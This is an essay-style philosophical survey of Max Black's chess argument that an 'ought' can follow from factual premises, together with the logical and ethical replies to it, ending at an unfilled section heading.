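# Max Black's chess argument against Hume's is–ought gap

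## Hume's passage and Black's chess argument

The is–ought problem is the question of whether a statement about what someone ought to do can follow from statements that only describe how things are. Philosophers trace the problem to a paragraph in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and many of them think it can't. Max Black gave a very short argument that it can in "The Gap Between 'Is' and 'Should'", published in the *Philosophical Review* in 1964. In Black's example, a chess player wants to checkmate an opponent, and only one move will do it, so the player should make that move. Both premises state facts, and the conclusion is about what the player should do. Critics have disputed whether the conclusion follows and how much the argument would prove if it did.

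A conclusion follows from premises when it is impossible for the premises all to be true and the conclusion false. A conclusion can follow from false premises, so whether it follows is separate from whether anyone should believe it.

### The passage in the *Treatise*

Hume's paragraph closes the first section of Book 3, in which he argues that people do not tell virtue from vice by reason. In every moral system he has read, he says, the author reasons for a while in the ordinary way, proving that God exists or making remarks about human affairs, in sentences joined by "is" and "is not". Then, without notice, every sentence contains "ought" or "ought not". Hume thinks this change is easy to miss but of the greatest importance. Because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he thinks the author should explain it. The author should also give a reason for what "seems altogether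 inconceivable", that this new relation can be deduced from others that are entirely different. Authors rarely do this. Hume advises readers to watch for the step, and expects this small amount of attention to overturn the common systems of morality.

As it stands, Hume's passage is a complaint about a missing explanation. Later philosophers drew from it the stronger thesis that no "ought" follows from any number of "is" statements. According to Ślęczek-Czakon's *Gilotyna Hume'a* (1992), almost nobody took up the passage until the twentieth century, when G. E. Moore's attack on defining "good" in natural terms (1903) sent readers back to Hume, although Moore had not mentioned him. The debate was at its height between 1949 and 1965. R. M. Hare and P. H. Nowell-Smith supplied what became the standard reading, that a conclusion cannot contain more than its premises do, so a moral conclusion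 needs a moral premise. Ślęczek-Czakon gives the example of obeying rules. It is a fact that obeying rules serves everyone's long-term interest, but to conclude that "we should obey rules", one has to add the moral principle that it is good to do what serves everyone's long-term interest.

It is doubtful that Hume meant anything so general. First Things' *Ought and Is* places the paragraph within his attack on moral rationalists such as Samuel Clarke, who held that people perceive moral truths much as they do mathematical ones, by grasping necessary relations between ideas. Hume thought that moral judgement rests on feeling, and in the next section he explains obligation on that basis. Read this way, the paragraph challenges the rationalists to show how their deduction works. In 1959 Alasdair MacIntyre went further, arguing, as Ślęczek-Czakon reports, that Hume himself justifies the rules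 of justice by pointing out that everyone gains from keeping them, which looks like a passage from fact to "ought". She also reports Geoffrey Hunter's suggestion (1962) that Hume may have counted moral statements as factual statements about what people feel, in which case there was no gap between the two. She thinks MacIntyre makes Hume too much of a rationalist. Hume's wording does favour the weaker readings, since he says only that the deduction seems inconceivable, which is a much weaker claim than that it is impossible.

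### Black's target

Black (1909–1988) came from Baku, studied mathematics at Cambridge, where he attended classes by Moore and Ludwig Wittgenstein, and taught at Cornell University from 1946. Newton Garver (2005), in *Black, Max (1909–1988)*, writes that Black preferred small, well-defined problems, respected ordinary language and disliked misplaced logical rigour. Black also had little patience with Hume's doubt about reasoning from past experience to the future.

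Stanisław Jedynak summarized Black's 1964 article in about a page of *Artykuły o treści etycznej w «The Philosophical Review»* (1967), published in the Polish journal *Etyka*. Black's own wording may well be more guarded than the summary. Black names the thesis "Hume's guillotine", a name still in use. According to Jedynak, he notes that writers such as Hare and Nowell-Smith quote Hume's paragraph in support of the thesis, and adds that nobody knows for certain whether Hume was denouncing a logical error or only voicing a doubt. Black therefore argues against the thesis itself, regardless of who first held it.

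To attack Hume's guillotine, Black needs a way to tell the two kinds of statement apart, and he uses their vocabulary. A factual statement contains "is" or "is not" and no word such as "should", "must" or "may". All others are should-statements. (Hume wrote "ought" where Black writes "should", but nothing in the argument depends on the difference.) The test stays close to Hume's own language, but it is rough. "Cruelty is wrong" counts as factual, though no defender of the guillotine would accept it as a factual premise. "Fischer wants to win" has no "is", so it passes only when recast as "it is the case that Fischer wants to win". These defects don't harm the chess argument, because its premises are easy to recast and contain no word of praise or blame. But because of them, passing the test is weak evidence that a statement is free of values.

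The breadth of the thesis matters more. The slogan "no ought from an is" has always been loose, and *First Things* lists five versions of it, which variously replace "ought" with imperatives, value judgements and normative claims. David Stove complains in *On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis* that Black picked the wrong version. He quotes Black as taking Hume to mean that "only statements of fact can follow from statements of fact". Stove replies that this is plainly false, because any factual statement *f* entails "*f* or not-*f*", which reports no fact. On his reading, Hume claimed only that no *ethical* statement can be deduced from a factual one.

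The point about "*f* or not-*f*" hardly affects Black's argument, because "it is raining or it is not raining" counts as factual by his vocabulary test. The restriction to ethics matters more. What to do with a chess queen is not usually a moral question, so someone who holds only the narrower thesis about ethics can accept the whole chess argument without giving up that thesis. Black's guillotine covers every "should", including those in chess and cookery, and his example could refute this wider thesis.

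### Two beliefs about logic

Black also tries to explain why Hume's guillotine is so popular. Jedynak reports that Black attributes this partly to two widespread beliefs about logic, both of which he rejects.

One belief is that should-statements and imperatives cannot serve as premises in valid reasoning. If so, logic could hardly connect them with facts. Black answers that people can and do reason from premises that describe nothing. For example, an order to shut every window in the house, together with the fact that the kitchen window is open, yields an order to shut the kitchen window. Hare and Nowell-Smith could not have disagreed, because on their own reading a moral conclusion needs a moral principle among its premises. The guillotine's best-known defenders can therefore give up this belief without weakening their position. A related belief, that should-statements are neither true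 nor false, reappeared in M. F. Cohen's 1965 reply to Black.

The other belief is that the conclusion of a valid argument can't contain a term that is missing from the premises. Under this rule, a conclusion containing "should" could never follow from premises without it. Black accepts the rule for the syllogism, the traditional form of argument in which two premises link three terms (all Greeks are human, all humans are mortal, so all Greeks are mortal). He denies that it holds for reasoning in general, and his counterexample has a single premise: a citizen is a person, so a married citizen is a married person. "Married" occurs only in the conclusion, but the inference is valid because anyone who is both married and a citizen must be both married and a person.

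The example refutes the rule, but it gives Black only limited support. The inference works because "married" means the same thing whatever noun follows it, whereas the meaning of "good" depends on the noun. A burglar is a person, but a good burglar may be a very bad person. The choice of "married" also makes no difference to the inference, which would work just as well with "bearded". Replacing "should" with "should not" in the chess argument would not leave a sensible conclusion.

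Ślęczek-Czakon reports another of Black's examples in which the word at issue is "ought" itself. Take three statements:

- *p*: vivisection causes gratuitous suffering to animals.
- *q*: no one ought to do anything that causes gratuitous suffering.
- *r*: no one ought to practise vivisection.

Logic alone guarantees that if *p* and *q* are both true, *r* is true, or (*p* ∧ *q*) → *r*. The rule of exportation turns this into *p* → (*q* → *r*). So from the factual claim *p* alone, it follows that *if* no one ought to do anything that causes gratuitous suffering, then no one ought to practise vivisection. The conclusion contains an "ought", although the premise does not. But a vivisector who rejects *q* can accept this conclusion and continue practising vivisection. Deriving an unconditional should-statement from factual premises would be a more serious challenge to Hume's guillotine.

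### The chess argument

Black's proposed counterexample is about Bobby Fischer, the young American grandmaster, and Mikhail Botvinnik, the Soviet player who had lost the world championship in 1963.

1. Fischer wants to mate Botvinnik.
2. The only way to mate Botvinnik is to make the queen move.
3. Therefore, Fischer should make the queen move.

The premise about Fischer's wish is factual, although a defender of the guillotine will examine it most closely because wanting something seems close to valuing it. A speaker can report a want without sharing it. Botvinnik could assert the same sentence with dismay, and a spectator who finds chess pointless could assert it with indifference. First Things reaches the same conclusion in discussing a reader's suggestion that an "ought" can be derived from an "is" plus a goal. It replies that a statement of someone's goal is already an "is" statement.

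Jedynak reports that Black insisted the conclusion is a real should-statement, not a factual statement in disguise. Someone who utters it is also performing an act, such as advising Fischer or urging him on. Ślęczek-Czakon reports that Black called this mixture a "hybrid", an evaluation that rests on facts and points to a course of action. She also gives the general pattern that he took the example to represent, the only-means principle. If an agent wants an end, and one act is the only way to reach it, the agent should do that act. Black held that conclusions of this pattern follow from their premises with logical necessity.

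An example position shows how much the argument depends on the word "only." Fischer has the white pieces and the move, with his king on g6 and his queen on h6. Botvinnik has only a king, on g8. (The letters name the columns of the board from White's left, and the numbers count the rows from White's side.) Mate means that a king is under attack and has no legal escape. Moving the queen to g7 gives mate because the queen then attacks the black king and every square it could move to, while Fischer's king protects the queen from capture. No other move mates at once, though several are worth considering.

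| Fischer's move | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Queen to g7 | Mate at once |
| Queen to h7, check | The black king must go to f8, and queen to f7 then mates |
| Queen to f4 | The black king must go to h8, and queen to f8 then mates |
| Queen to h8, check | The black king takes the queen, and the game is a draw |
| King to f6 | Botvinnik is not in check and has no legal move: stalemate, a draw |

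If "mate Botvinnik" means mating him sooner or later, the premise about the only way is false, because queen to h7 and queen to f4 also lead to mate, one move later. The premise must therefore mean mating him on this move. Fischer's wish must mean the same, or the two premises would concern different aims and nothing would follow from them together. If Fischer merely wants to win, he has at least three good moves, and the only-means principle does not determine which he should make. "The queen move" must also refer to one particular move, since queen to h8 is a queen move too, but it gives up the win.

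Chess is a convenient choice for Black because anyone who knows the rules can check the premise about the board, once it is precisely worded, without judging whether winning at chess is worth anything. In most of life, it is hard to find an end that can be achieved in only one way, and even harder to prove that there is no other.

### Comparison with the promise argument

A few months before Black's article, the same journal published another attempt to refute the thesis, John Searle's *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964). Jedynak notes that Black wrote his article independently. Searle starts from the fact that Jones has said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." In ordinary circumstances, saying this is making a promise. To promise is by definition to place oneself under an obligation, so Jones is under an obligation and, other things being equal, ought to pay.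 The step from fact to "ought" relies on the institution of promising, whose rules determine what counts as taking on an obligation.

Chess is also an institution, and its rules determine what counts as mate. But no rule requires a player to give mate, and the "should" in Black's conclusion comes from Fischer's wanting to. Searle insists that his own "ought" does not come from a desire, so Jones ought to pay regardless of what he wants. Without the premise about what Fischer wants, the chess argument has only a fact about the board, so many readers suspect that its "should" holds only for someone who wants to give mate.

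## Does the conclusion follow from the premises?

Black thought the conclusion follows from the premises. As Jedynak summarizes him in *Artykuły o treści etycznej w «The Philosophical Review»*, the two premises give good and compelling reasons to accept that Fischer should make the queen move, and anyone who accepts them but rejects the conclusion is presumably joking or using the words differently.

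Reasons can be compelling without proving the conclusion, though. Jedynak also describes *How Not to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), James and Judith Thomson's reply to Searle's promise argument. Their example is a ring that looks like gold, weighs what gold would weigh, has a jeweller's mark and came from a jeweller. These facts entitle its owner to call it gold, and anyone who doubts it should say why. But the ring could still be gold-plated tungsten, so it doesn't follow that it is gold. Someone who suspects tungsten has not misunderstood the word "gold". Black makes a stronger claim for the chess argument, that nobody who is serious and understands "should" could reject its conclusion.

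Black allows that a person might state the premises without stating the conclusion. Botvinnik knows what Fischer wants and can see the board, but he has every reason to keep quiet. According to Jedynak, Black sees nothing irrational in withholding such advice. Black concludes that there is a gap between reasoning and acting, which only the agent can close by committing to an act. In theory, anyone who knows the premises and how the words are used can still reach the conclusion, so Black sees no need for a special practical logic. R. Binkley's *A Theory of Practical Reason* (1965), in the same journal, also found too little difference between practical and theoretical reasoning to justify a separate logic.

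This concession does little harm to Black's argument, since people can keep any conclusion to themselves. A doctor can read out test results without giving the diagnosis. But the example does show that the conclusion, though speakers often use it to give advice, must have a meaning apart from that use. Botvinnik can think "Fischer should make the queen move" while hoping that Fischer misses it, and he advises nobody by thinking it.

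### Cohen's reply

M. F. Cohen denied that Black's conclusion follows from his premises in *"Is" and "Should": An Unbridged Gap* (1965). Cohen takes Black to distinguish should-statements from factual ones by their function, which is to advise or urge. Advice encourages or permits an act rather than reporting anything, so unlike a factual statement, it is neither true nor false. Since a valid argument with true premises must have a true conclusion, no valid argument can end in a should-statement. Any connection between Black's premises and his conclusion must therefore be something other than entailment.

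Black's official test was based on vocabulary, which leaves open whether should-statements can be true. Cohen's argument would also rule out too much. Hare and Nowell-Smith assumed that a moral conclusion follows once the premises include a moral principle, but it still wouldn't follow if no valid argument can end in a should-statement.

There is a more general objection, which Peter Geach developed in the 1960s from an idea of Gottlob Frege's. A sentence can occur inside a longer one without anybody asserting it, and it has to keep its meaning there. Under the rules of chess, a player who deliberately touches a piece must move it if possible, so a spectator might reason:

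1. If Fischer should make the queen move, he should not touch his king first.
2. Fischer should make the queen move.
3. Therefore, he should not touch his king first.

This argument is plainly valid. Yet someone with no idea what Fischer should do can assert the first line without recommending the queen move. If the second line were only a recommendation, the same words would mean different things in the two lines, and the argument would be an equivocation. People also say things like "it's true that he should move the queen, but he hasn't seen it", which makes no sense on Cohen's view.

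Cohen could retreat to a weaker position. In *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, Pigden describes how the logician Gerhard Schurz gives should-statements the values 1 and 0, while allowing that they may not be true or false in the ordinary sense. An argument is then valid if the conclusion must have the value 1 whenever the premises do. On this approach, should-statements might report no facts and still follow from other statements. It is still an open question whether Fischer's "should" follows from these two premises, and the answer depends on what kind of validity Black had in mind.

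### Form and meaning

Charles Pigden, a philosopher at the University of Otago, complains that people in the 1960s debate "chucked around" words like "entails" without saying what they meant. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, he distinguishes formal validity from validity by meaning, using the argument "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife". This argument is not formally valid, because its form alone does not rule out a true premise with a false conclusion. "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers" has the same form. But the Fritz argument is valid by meaning, because the meanings of "bachelor" and "wife" do rule this out. Adding the premise "no bachelor has a wife", which is true by definition, makes it formally valid as well.

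The chess argument fails the test of form in the same way. If one keeps both premises but changes the verb in the conclusion, to get "Fischer *regrets* making the queen move", nobody would accept the result. The original argument becomes formally valid only if one adds the only-means principle, that an agent who wants an end should do the one act that will reach it. If that principle is true by definition, as "no bachelor has a wife" is, then the original argument was already valid because of what its words mean. Black's remark that a dissenter must be using words differently suggests that he believed something like this. If the principle is a substantive claim about how people should act, the argument was missing a premise, and a defender of the is–ought gap will say that this premise is a should-statement.

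The two kinds of validity correspond to two versions of the guillotine. Pigden distinguishes the claim that no *formally valid* argument leads from non-moral premises to a moral conclusion from the stronger claim that no argument *valid by meaning* does. He thinks Hume held only the weaker claim. Hume's logic professor at Edinburgh, Colin Drummond, taught that a conclusion follows "not materially but formally", so the distinction was available to Hume. Hume also defined virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation". By that definition, a fact about spectators' feelings entails, by meaning, that something is a virtue. If Pigden is right, Black's argument could succeed without contradicting Hume.

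### The only-means principle as a formula

Some symbols make it easier to see what the extra premise does. Let E stand for "Fischer mates Botvinnik on this move" and A for "Fischer makes the queen move". Write W for "Fischer wants it to be the case that", O for "it should be the case that", ◇ for "it is possible that" and □ for "it is necessary that", where the position on the board and the rules of chess fix what is possible. The principle is then:

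(WE ∧ ◇E ∧ □(E → A)) → OA

On this principle, if Fischer wants mate, mate is possible, and there is no mate without the queen move, then he should make the queen move. The principle includes the condition that mate is possible because "the only way" implies that there is a way. Without that condition, if mate were impossible, □(E → A) would hold for every act A, and the principle would imply that a player who wanted mate should perform every act.

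A bridge principle, in Schurz's sense, contains at least one letter that occurs both inside the scope of an O and outside every O. A is such a letter here, since it occurs in □(E → A) and in OA. This repetition is how the conclusion can recommend one particular act, whose description comes from the factual premise about the board.

A more familiar bridge principle, which Schurz thinks might be a truth of logic, looks similar:

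□(E → A) → (OE → OA)

By this principle, if mate requires the queen move and Fischer *ought* to give mate, he ought to make the queen move. Black can't use it because it requires an "ought" about the end, and he starts with only a want. Schurz also proved that this principle and "ought implies can" together produce only trivial results from factual premises. They allow one to infer that something ought to be so only where one can equally infer that it *is* so. The only-means principle is much stronger. It implies that Fischer should make the queen move even though Black's premises don't guarantee that he will, since he may be short of time and overlook it.

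### Theorems about "is" and "ought"

Four years before Black's article, Arthur Prior, who had once defended the guillotine, refuted its simplest version by logic alone. His best-known counterexample starts from the fact that the English commonly drink tea. It follows that either the English commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The argument is formally valid, because a true statement stays true when one adds "or" and any other statement. If someone replies that the conclusion isn't a should-statement, then it can serve as a factual premise. Together with "the English do not commonly drink tea", it entails that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Humberstone points out in *A Farewell to Fragility* that the argument needs only one factual statement whose negation is also factual. The "either/or" sentence is a should-statement by Black's own vocabulary test, so Prior's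 example had already refuted the wide thesis that Black attacked.

Few people feel that Prior has found a way of learning what anyone ought to do. Pigden's explanation is that the argument's validity doesn't depend on the word "ought". "Either the English commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" follows from the same premise. Pigden proved that if a non-logical word appears in the conclusion of a formally valid argument but not in the premises, one can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other word of the same grammatical type, and the argument remains valid. The "ought" in Black's examples from the previous section can be replaced too. The vivisection argument, for instance, still works if one replaces "ought to do" with "does": if no one does anything that causes gratuitous suffering, no one practises vivisection.

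Pigden's proof assumes that "ought" is an ordinary word and not a logical one like "not" or "or". Schurz assumes that it is a logical word and gets a parallel result. If a conclusion containing "ought" follows from ought-free premises without any bridge principle, it still follows when whatever comes after the "ought" is replaced. If the premises implied that people ought to smite the godless, they would also imply that people ought to smite the godly, so such an argument can never support one act over another.

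The chess argument recommends one act over another. Nobody thinks that Black's premises support "Fischer should *not* make the queen move" equally well. So if either theorem applies, the argument is not formally valid, as the "regrets" version has already shown. Neither theorem applies to arguments that are valid because of what their terms mean, a point Pigden stresses and illustrates with hedgehogs. No formally valid argument leads from "there is an *Erinaceus europaeus* on the lawn" to "there is a hedgehog on the lawn", but the second still follows from the first because the two terms name the same animal.

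Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, takes an example from Gideon Rosen that is closer to Black's. Let "to flurg" mean to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. "Lauren is in front of children" then entails, by the meaning of "flurg", that Lauren ought not to flurg. This "ought" is not part of an "either/or", but the conclusion doesn't help Lauren, because she would already have to know which acts count as flurging. Fischer's conclusion, by contrast, describes the act in terms of pieces and squares. Singer proposes restricting the is–ought gap to conclusions whose "ought" matters to someone who accepts the premises. Black's conclusion passes that test, unlike Prior's tea-drinking conclusion, so the chess argument, if it is valid, counts against Singer's version of the gap too.

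### Russell's barrier

Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), the most thorough recent study of the logic, treats the is–ought gap as one of five barriers. The other four block inferences from particular cases to universal claims, from the past to the future, from what is so to what must be so, and from statements without words like "I" and "here" to statements with them. Philosophers take these four almost for granted, and Russell thinks the case for the is–ought barrier is as strong.

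The proof uses a standard account of "ought", on which something ought to be the case if it is the case in every ideal world. A world here is a complete way that things might go. A statement is normative if changing which worlds count as ideal can change whether it is true, and descriptive otherwise. If some descriptive premises are true, and some choice of ideal worlds makes the conclusion false, then switching to that choice leaves the premises true, because they are descriptive. The premises can therefore be true while the conclusion is false, so the conclusion does not follow from them.

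To apply the method to Fischer, we can choose ideal worlds in which he moves his king and allows Botvinnik a draw. Fischer's wish and the position on the board do not change, but "Fischer should make the queen move" is now false.

Black would naturally reply that this choice of ideal worlds isn't allowed. If "should" means what he thinks it means, then given Fischer's wish and the position, a world is ideal only if Fischer makes the queen move in it. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell limits the barrier because of cases like "Fischer cannot castle, so it is not the case that he ought to castle", which is valid if "ought" implies "can". Her barrier holds *unless* the conclusion stays true under every choice of ideal worlds that the premises leave open. With Black's restriction, the chess argument would fall under that exception. But one can make almost any argument valid by forbidding the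 cases in which it fails, and Pigden warns that logicians who restrict the permitted interpretations of "ought" risk smuggling in substantial assumptions. Black's restriction restates the only-means principle, so it can't be evidence for that principle.

Christopher John Searle goes too far when he concludes, in his review *Barriers to Entailment by Gillian Russell* (2024), that Hume was right and that the debate should now be closed. In another review of the book, *Barriers to Entailment* (2025), Pigden considers the view that certain natural facts *necessarily* bring moral facts with them. He replies that a statement linking the two, even if necessarily true, would not be true by logic and so would not threaten the theorem. For the same reason, the only-means principle doesn't threaten the theorem, and the theorem can't refute the principle. The proof doesn't help Cohen either, since Pigden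 points out that a barrier of the same kind separates the past from the future, and nobody infers from it that statements about the future lack a truth-value.

As Magnus and Mandle (2014) report in *What kind of is-ought gap is there and what kind ought there be?*, Russell argues that counterexamples that rely on meaning would prove too much, because similar ones would cross the other barriers, and nobody thinks that a clever definition can reveal the future. This seems right about flurging, but it is less clear that it works against Black, who invents no word and relies on the ordinary sense of "should". Magnus and Mandle also point out that scientists predict the future from the past by reasoning that makes their conclusions likely without guaranteeing them, and suggest that people might get from facts to "ought" in a similar way. Someone who says "the weather is gorgeous, so we ought to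 have a picnic" may be reasoning like this. A defender of the chess argument could say that it works this way too, but would then give up Black's claim that the conclusion follows necessarily.

Stove's complaint that Hume's thesis concerns only ethical conclusions applies even if Black is right about the meaning of "should". *On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis* also restates part of that thesis in terms of probability: given any factual statement, the probability of an ethical statement is always less than the maximum. If the chess argument is valid by meaning, a person who is certain of both premises should be equally certain that Fischer should make the queen move, but this doesn't make any *ethical* statement certain. Pigden's own chess example supports the same point. If Carlsen has just put Anand in check, it follows that Anand ought to move his king, block the attack or take the attacking piece,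 but only "according to the rules of chess". The rules don't require Fischer to give mate, so if his "should" has an unstated qualification too, it is presumably "given what he wants".

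## Does the "should" hold only for someone with that aim?

If Fischer no longer wanted to mate Botvinnik, people would have no grounds for telling him to make the queen move. Much of morality seems different, since people who don't care about keeping promises still ought to keep them. Immanuel Kant gave the standard account of this difference in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which apply to people as means to ends they have, from categorical imperatives, which apply whatever their ends. He thought that all moral requirements were categorical.

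Wittgenstein made a similar distinction in a lecture on ethics, which the *Philosophical Review* printed in 1965, the year after Black's article. He said a bad tennis player can answer criticism by saying he doesn't want to play any better, and the critic has nothing to add, but someone who has told an outrageous lie can't answer criticism by saying he doesn't want to behave any better.

Kant found hypothetical imperatives easy to explain because he held that fully rational people who will an end also will the necessary means within their power, and that this is true by meaning. His principle doesn't by itself support Black, since it is about what rational people *will*, and Black's conclusion is about what Fischer *should do*. Kant also saw that a hypothetical imperative doesn't show that the end is good. He considered the instructions a doctor needs to cure a patient and those a poisoner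 needs to kill him equally good, in that each set achieves its purpose.

### Two cases in which the premises stay true

The only-means principle makes no exception for wicked ends or conflicting duties, so it is easy to test.

Suppose Fischer has the same position, but his opponent is a sick child and he has promised to let the child win. The child has only a king and can't mate him, but Fischer can keep his promise by resigning. He still wants to give mate, though, and only queen to g7 will do it on this move. Both of Black's premises are true, but Fischer should resign instead of moving the queen.

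In the other case, a poisoner wants to kill someone and has prepared too small a dose. The only way to kill the victim is to give a larger one. Again both premises are true, but hardly anyone would conclude that the poisoner should give the larger dose.

The "should" in these verdicts is unqualified, meaning that it takes everything relevant into account. The case of the child is particularly damaging to Black, because adding a premise to a valid argument can't make it invalid. If his two premises proved that Fischer should make the queen move, they would still prove it when the promise was added. Black could reply that Fischer made no such promise to Botvinnik, but the premises don't rule out such a promise or any other reason against the move.

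Speakers also use "should" in an aim-relative sense, to say what an aim requires without endorsing the aim. In this sense, Fischer should make the queen move and the poisoner should give the larger dose. In *Oughts and Ends*, Finlay (2009) notes that he can judge that a murderer who wants to escape detection ought to use poison, without approving of poisoning at all.

But on the aim-relative reading, the conclusion looks like another factual statement. As Jedynak reports, Wittgenstein held in the same lecture that any relative value judgement can be turned into a description. A "good chair", for example, is a chair that serves purposes fixed in advance. Similarly, "given his aim, Fischer should make the queen move" seems to mean only that he won't give mate without it, which Black has already stated in his second premise.

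Black therefore faces a dilemma. If his "should" is unqualified, the conclusion doesn't follow. If the "should" is relative to an aim, the conclusion follows but only states a fact, and nobody denies that factual conclusions can follow from factual premises. Black insisted that his conclusion was not a disguised factual statement, so he can't accept the second option as it stands.

### Ordinary advice, reasons and exceptions

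Black could reply that the "should" of ordinary advice is a genuine "should", though not a moral one. Smart (1984), in *Ethics, Persuasion and Truth*, doubts that "ought" has separate moral and non-moral senses in the way that "bank" has two senses. A mechanic ought to use a screwdriver and a burglar may use the wrong jemmy, and people use the same "ought" and "wrong" to discuss morality. Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, had already argued that "should" and "ought" ordinarily concern what is good or bad for something. Machinery, for example, should be oiled because it runs badly without oil. She thought that "ought" acquired its special moral sense, something like a court's verdict, from the belief in a divine lawgiver, and that philosophers would do best to drop this sense because it had outlasted the belief. Phillips and Mounce, in *On Morality's having a Point*, describe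 the resulting view, on which a man ought to be honest just as a plant ought to be watered, and cite Black's article alongside work by Anscombe and Philippa Foot.

Anscombe herself points out a drawback of this reply. She finds nothing suspicious in inferring what a plant needs from facts about the plant. Whether anyone waters it depends on whether they want it to flourish, but it needs the water either way. Someone following Hume could answer, correctly in Anscombe's view, that "needs" follows from "is" only because statements about needs report a kind of fact, and that "morally ought" still doesn't follow. If Fischer's "should" is like the plant's "needs", it is a real "should", but the conclusion is factual.

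Alternatively, the conclusion might mean only that Fischer has one reason among others to make the queen move. His wish gives him that reason, but his promise to the child gives him a stronger reason to resign. Finlay attributes a view of this kind to Mark Schroeder, who thinks that anyone who desires an end has a reason to take the means. Saying that Fischer has a reason seems to go beyond describing the board, so Black might avoid the second half of the dilemma with this reply.

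The reply makes the conclusion much weaker, however. Fischer can have a reason to move his queen and a reason to resign, but it can't be true, all things considered, that he should do both. Advice usually picks one option. The reply also implies that the poisoner has some reason, if only a very weak one, to give the larger dose. Schroeder is willing to accept results like this, and in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) he argues that people have a great many reasons too weak to mention. Others think that a wish to murder gives no reason to do what the murder requires. Both sides know what "wants" and "reason" mean, so it is hard to maintain that wants provide reasons simply by definition.

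Black could also say that Fischer should make the queen move *other things being equal*. According to Jedynak, James and Judith Thomson distinguished two readings of this phrase in their reply to Searle's promise argument. On the weak reading, the people considering the case know of no reason against the act. On the strong reading, there is no such reason. Spectators who haven't heard about Fischer's promise to the child satisfy the weak condition, but he still shouldn't give mate. The conclusion follows only on the strong reading, and the Thomsons argued that the premise that there is no reason against the act is a value judgement.

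One could move the condition into the conclusion: *if* nothing outweighs Fischer's wish, he should make the queen move. Pigden defends this approach in the case of promises. He says that "You ought to obey the sovereign's commands" is also a conditional, since it applies only if the sovereign commands something, and it is still a controversial moral claim. But he doesn't think the corresponding conditional about promises is true by meaning. William Godwin, the eighteenth-century radical, understood promising and denied that a promise, as such, obliges anyone. Someone could take the same attitude to wants. It is fairly common to think that a wish to poison someone does nothing to support doing it, and one could hold, more eccentrically, that Fischer's wish does nothing to support the queen move even when nothing opposes it.

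### A "should" that covers the whole conditional

John Broome proposed a different repair in *Normative Requirements* (1999). On this approach, the mistake is to attach "should" to the act alone. What people should do is make sure that *if they intend an end, they take the necessary means*. In the symbols used earlier, and assuming that mate is possible only by the queen move, the two principles are:

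- Only-means principle: WE → OA
- Broome's repair: O(WE → A)

Here W has to stand for intending rather than wanting. On the repaired principle, Fischer should either make the queen move or give up the aim of mating. It doesn't follow that he should make the move, even if he has the aim. Suppose the ideal worlds are those in which Fischer keeps his promise to the child. In all of them he has given up the aim and resigns, so "if he has the aim, he makes the move" is true in every ideal world. In the actual world he still has the aim. O(WE → A) and WE are therefore both true, but OA is false. Likewise, the poisoner should either give the larger dose or stop trying to kill, and only stopping is morally permissible.

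The repair explains what is wrong with people who keep an aim and refuse to do what it requires, without implying that anyone should commit murder. But it also doesn't imply that Fischer should move the queen, which was Black's conclusion. The requirement applies to Fischer whether or not he has the aim, so the fact that he has it does nothing to establish the requirement. If he also *ought* to have the aim, then he ought to make the move, but Black was trying to avoid relying on an "ought" premise.

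In *The Scope of Instrumental Reason* (2004), Schroeder objects, among other things, that the repair treats every way of complying as equally good. As Finlay reports, Schroeder counts three ways: taking the means, giving up the end, and acting so that the means no longer works. Fischer could therefore comply by knocking over the board so that the queen move no longer gives mate, which seems a strange way to be reasonable about chess. It is less strange for the poisoner to pour the poison away, but the reason to do so is to save the victim's life, which has little to do with consistency. Schroeder's objection suggests that an aim supports its means in a way that the repaired principle misses. It doesn't restore the unqualified conclusion, since his own alternative gives Fischer only a reason to move the queen.

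### Is Fischer's wish a plain fact?

If the premise "Fischer wants to mate Botvinnik" already contained an "ought", the argument would fail as a counterexample whatever its conclusion meant. Whether it does depends on what "wants" means. It could mean that Fischer feels an urge to give mate, as someone who has given up smoking feels an urge to smoke. It could also mean that he has decided to do it, or that he thinks it is worth doing.

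An urge is a psychological fact, but it gives "should" very little support. A former smoker's urge for a cigarette, for example, hardly shows that he should smoke one. A decision is more promising, because someone who decides on an end and ignores the means is failing by a standard that the decision introduced. But it is still a fact that Fischer has decided, and Botvinnik could learn it by watching him. The statement that Fischer *thinks* mate is worth pursuing is also factual, since it reports his opinion. The premise stops being factual only if the speaker means that mate really is worth pursuing. First Things, which also counts goals as facts, compares "ought" to the solution of an engineering problem. If the aim is a bridge that won't collapse in the wind, the engineer can use materials science to work out what ought to be done.

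Finlay reports that Christine Korsgaard and Jean Hampton hold that a hypothetical imperative is true only if the agent ought to intend the end. If so, Black needs a further premise, that Fischer ought to try to mate. Finlay objects with the case of a man called Max, who is wanted by the police. Two people who agree that Max ought to give himself up can still ask whether, in order to evade arrest, he ought to mingle with the crowd. The question makes sense, and the answer may well be yes. This shows that an aim-relative "should" requires no "ought" about the end. An unqualified "should" may require one, and the poisoner case gives good reason to think so.

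### What the rules of chess require

The rules of chess also impose an "ought" that doesn't depend on what the players want. In Pigden's example, Anand is in check and ought to get out of it even if he is bored and hopes to lose. But the rules don't rank the legal replies to the check, and Anand needs an aim to choose between them.

In the chess argument, the rules affect whether the second premise is true. If Fischer touches his king first, he has to move it. He may want mate as much as before, but no legal move now gives mate, so the second premise is false.

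Pigden thinks that an "ought" based on rules is never a moral "ought" by itself, and he uses a duel to illustrate this. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington challenged Lord Winchelsea, who had publicly accused him of deceit. According to the rules of duelling, Winchelsea ought to have apologized or fought. Someone who thinks duelling barbaric can agree about the rules and deny that he had any such duty. To get from the rules to a duty, one needs the further premise that people ought to obey those rules. Likewise, to get from "given his aim, Fischer should" to an unqualified "Fischer should", one needs the premise that people ought to do what their aims require, and the poisoner is a counterexample to that.

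### Finlay and Foot on moral oughts

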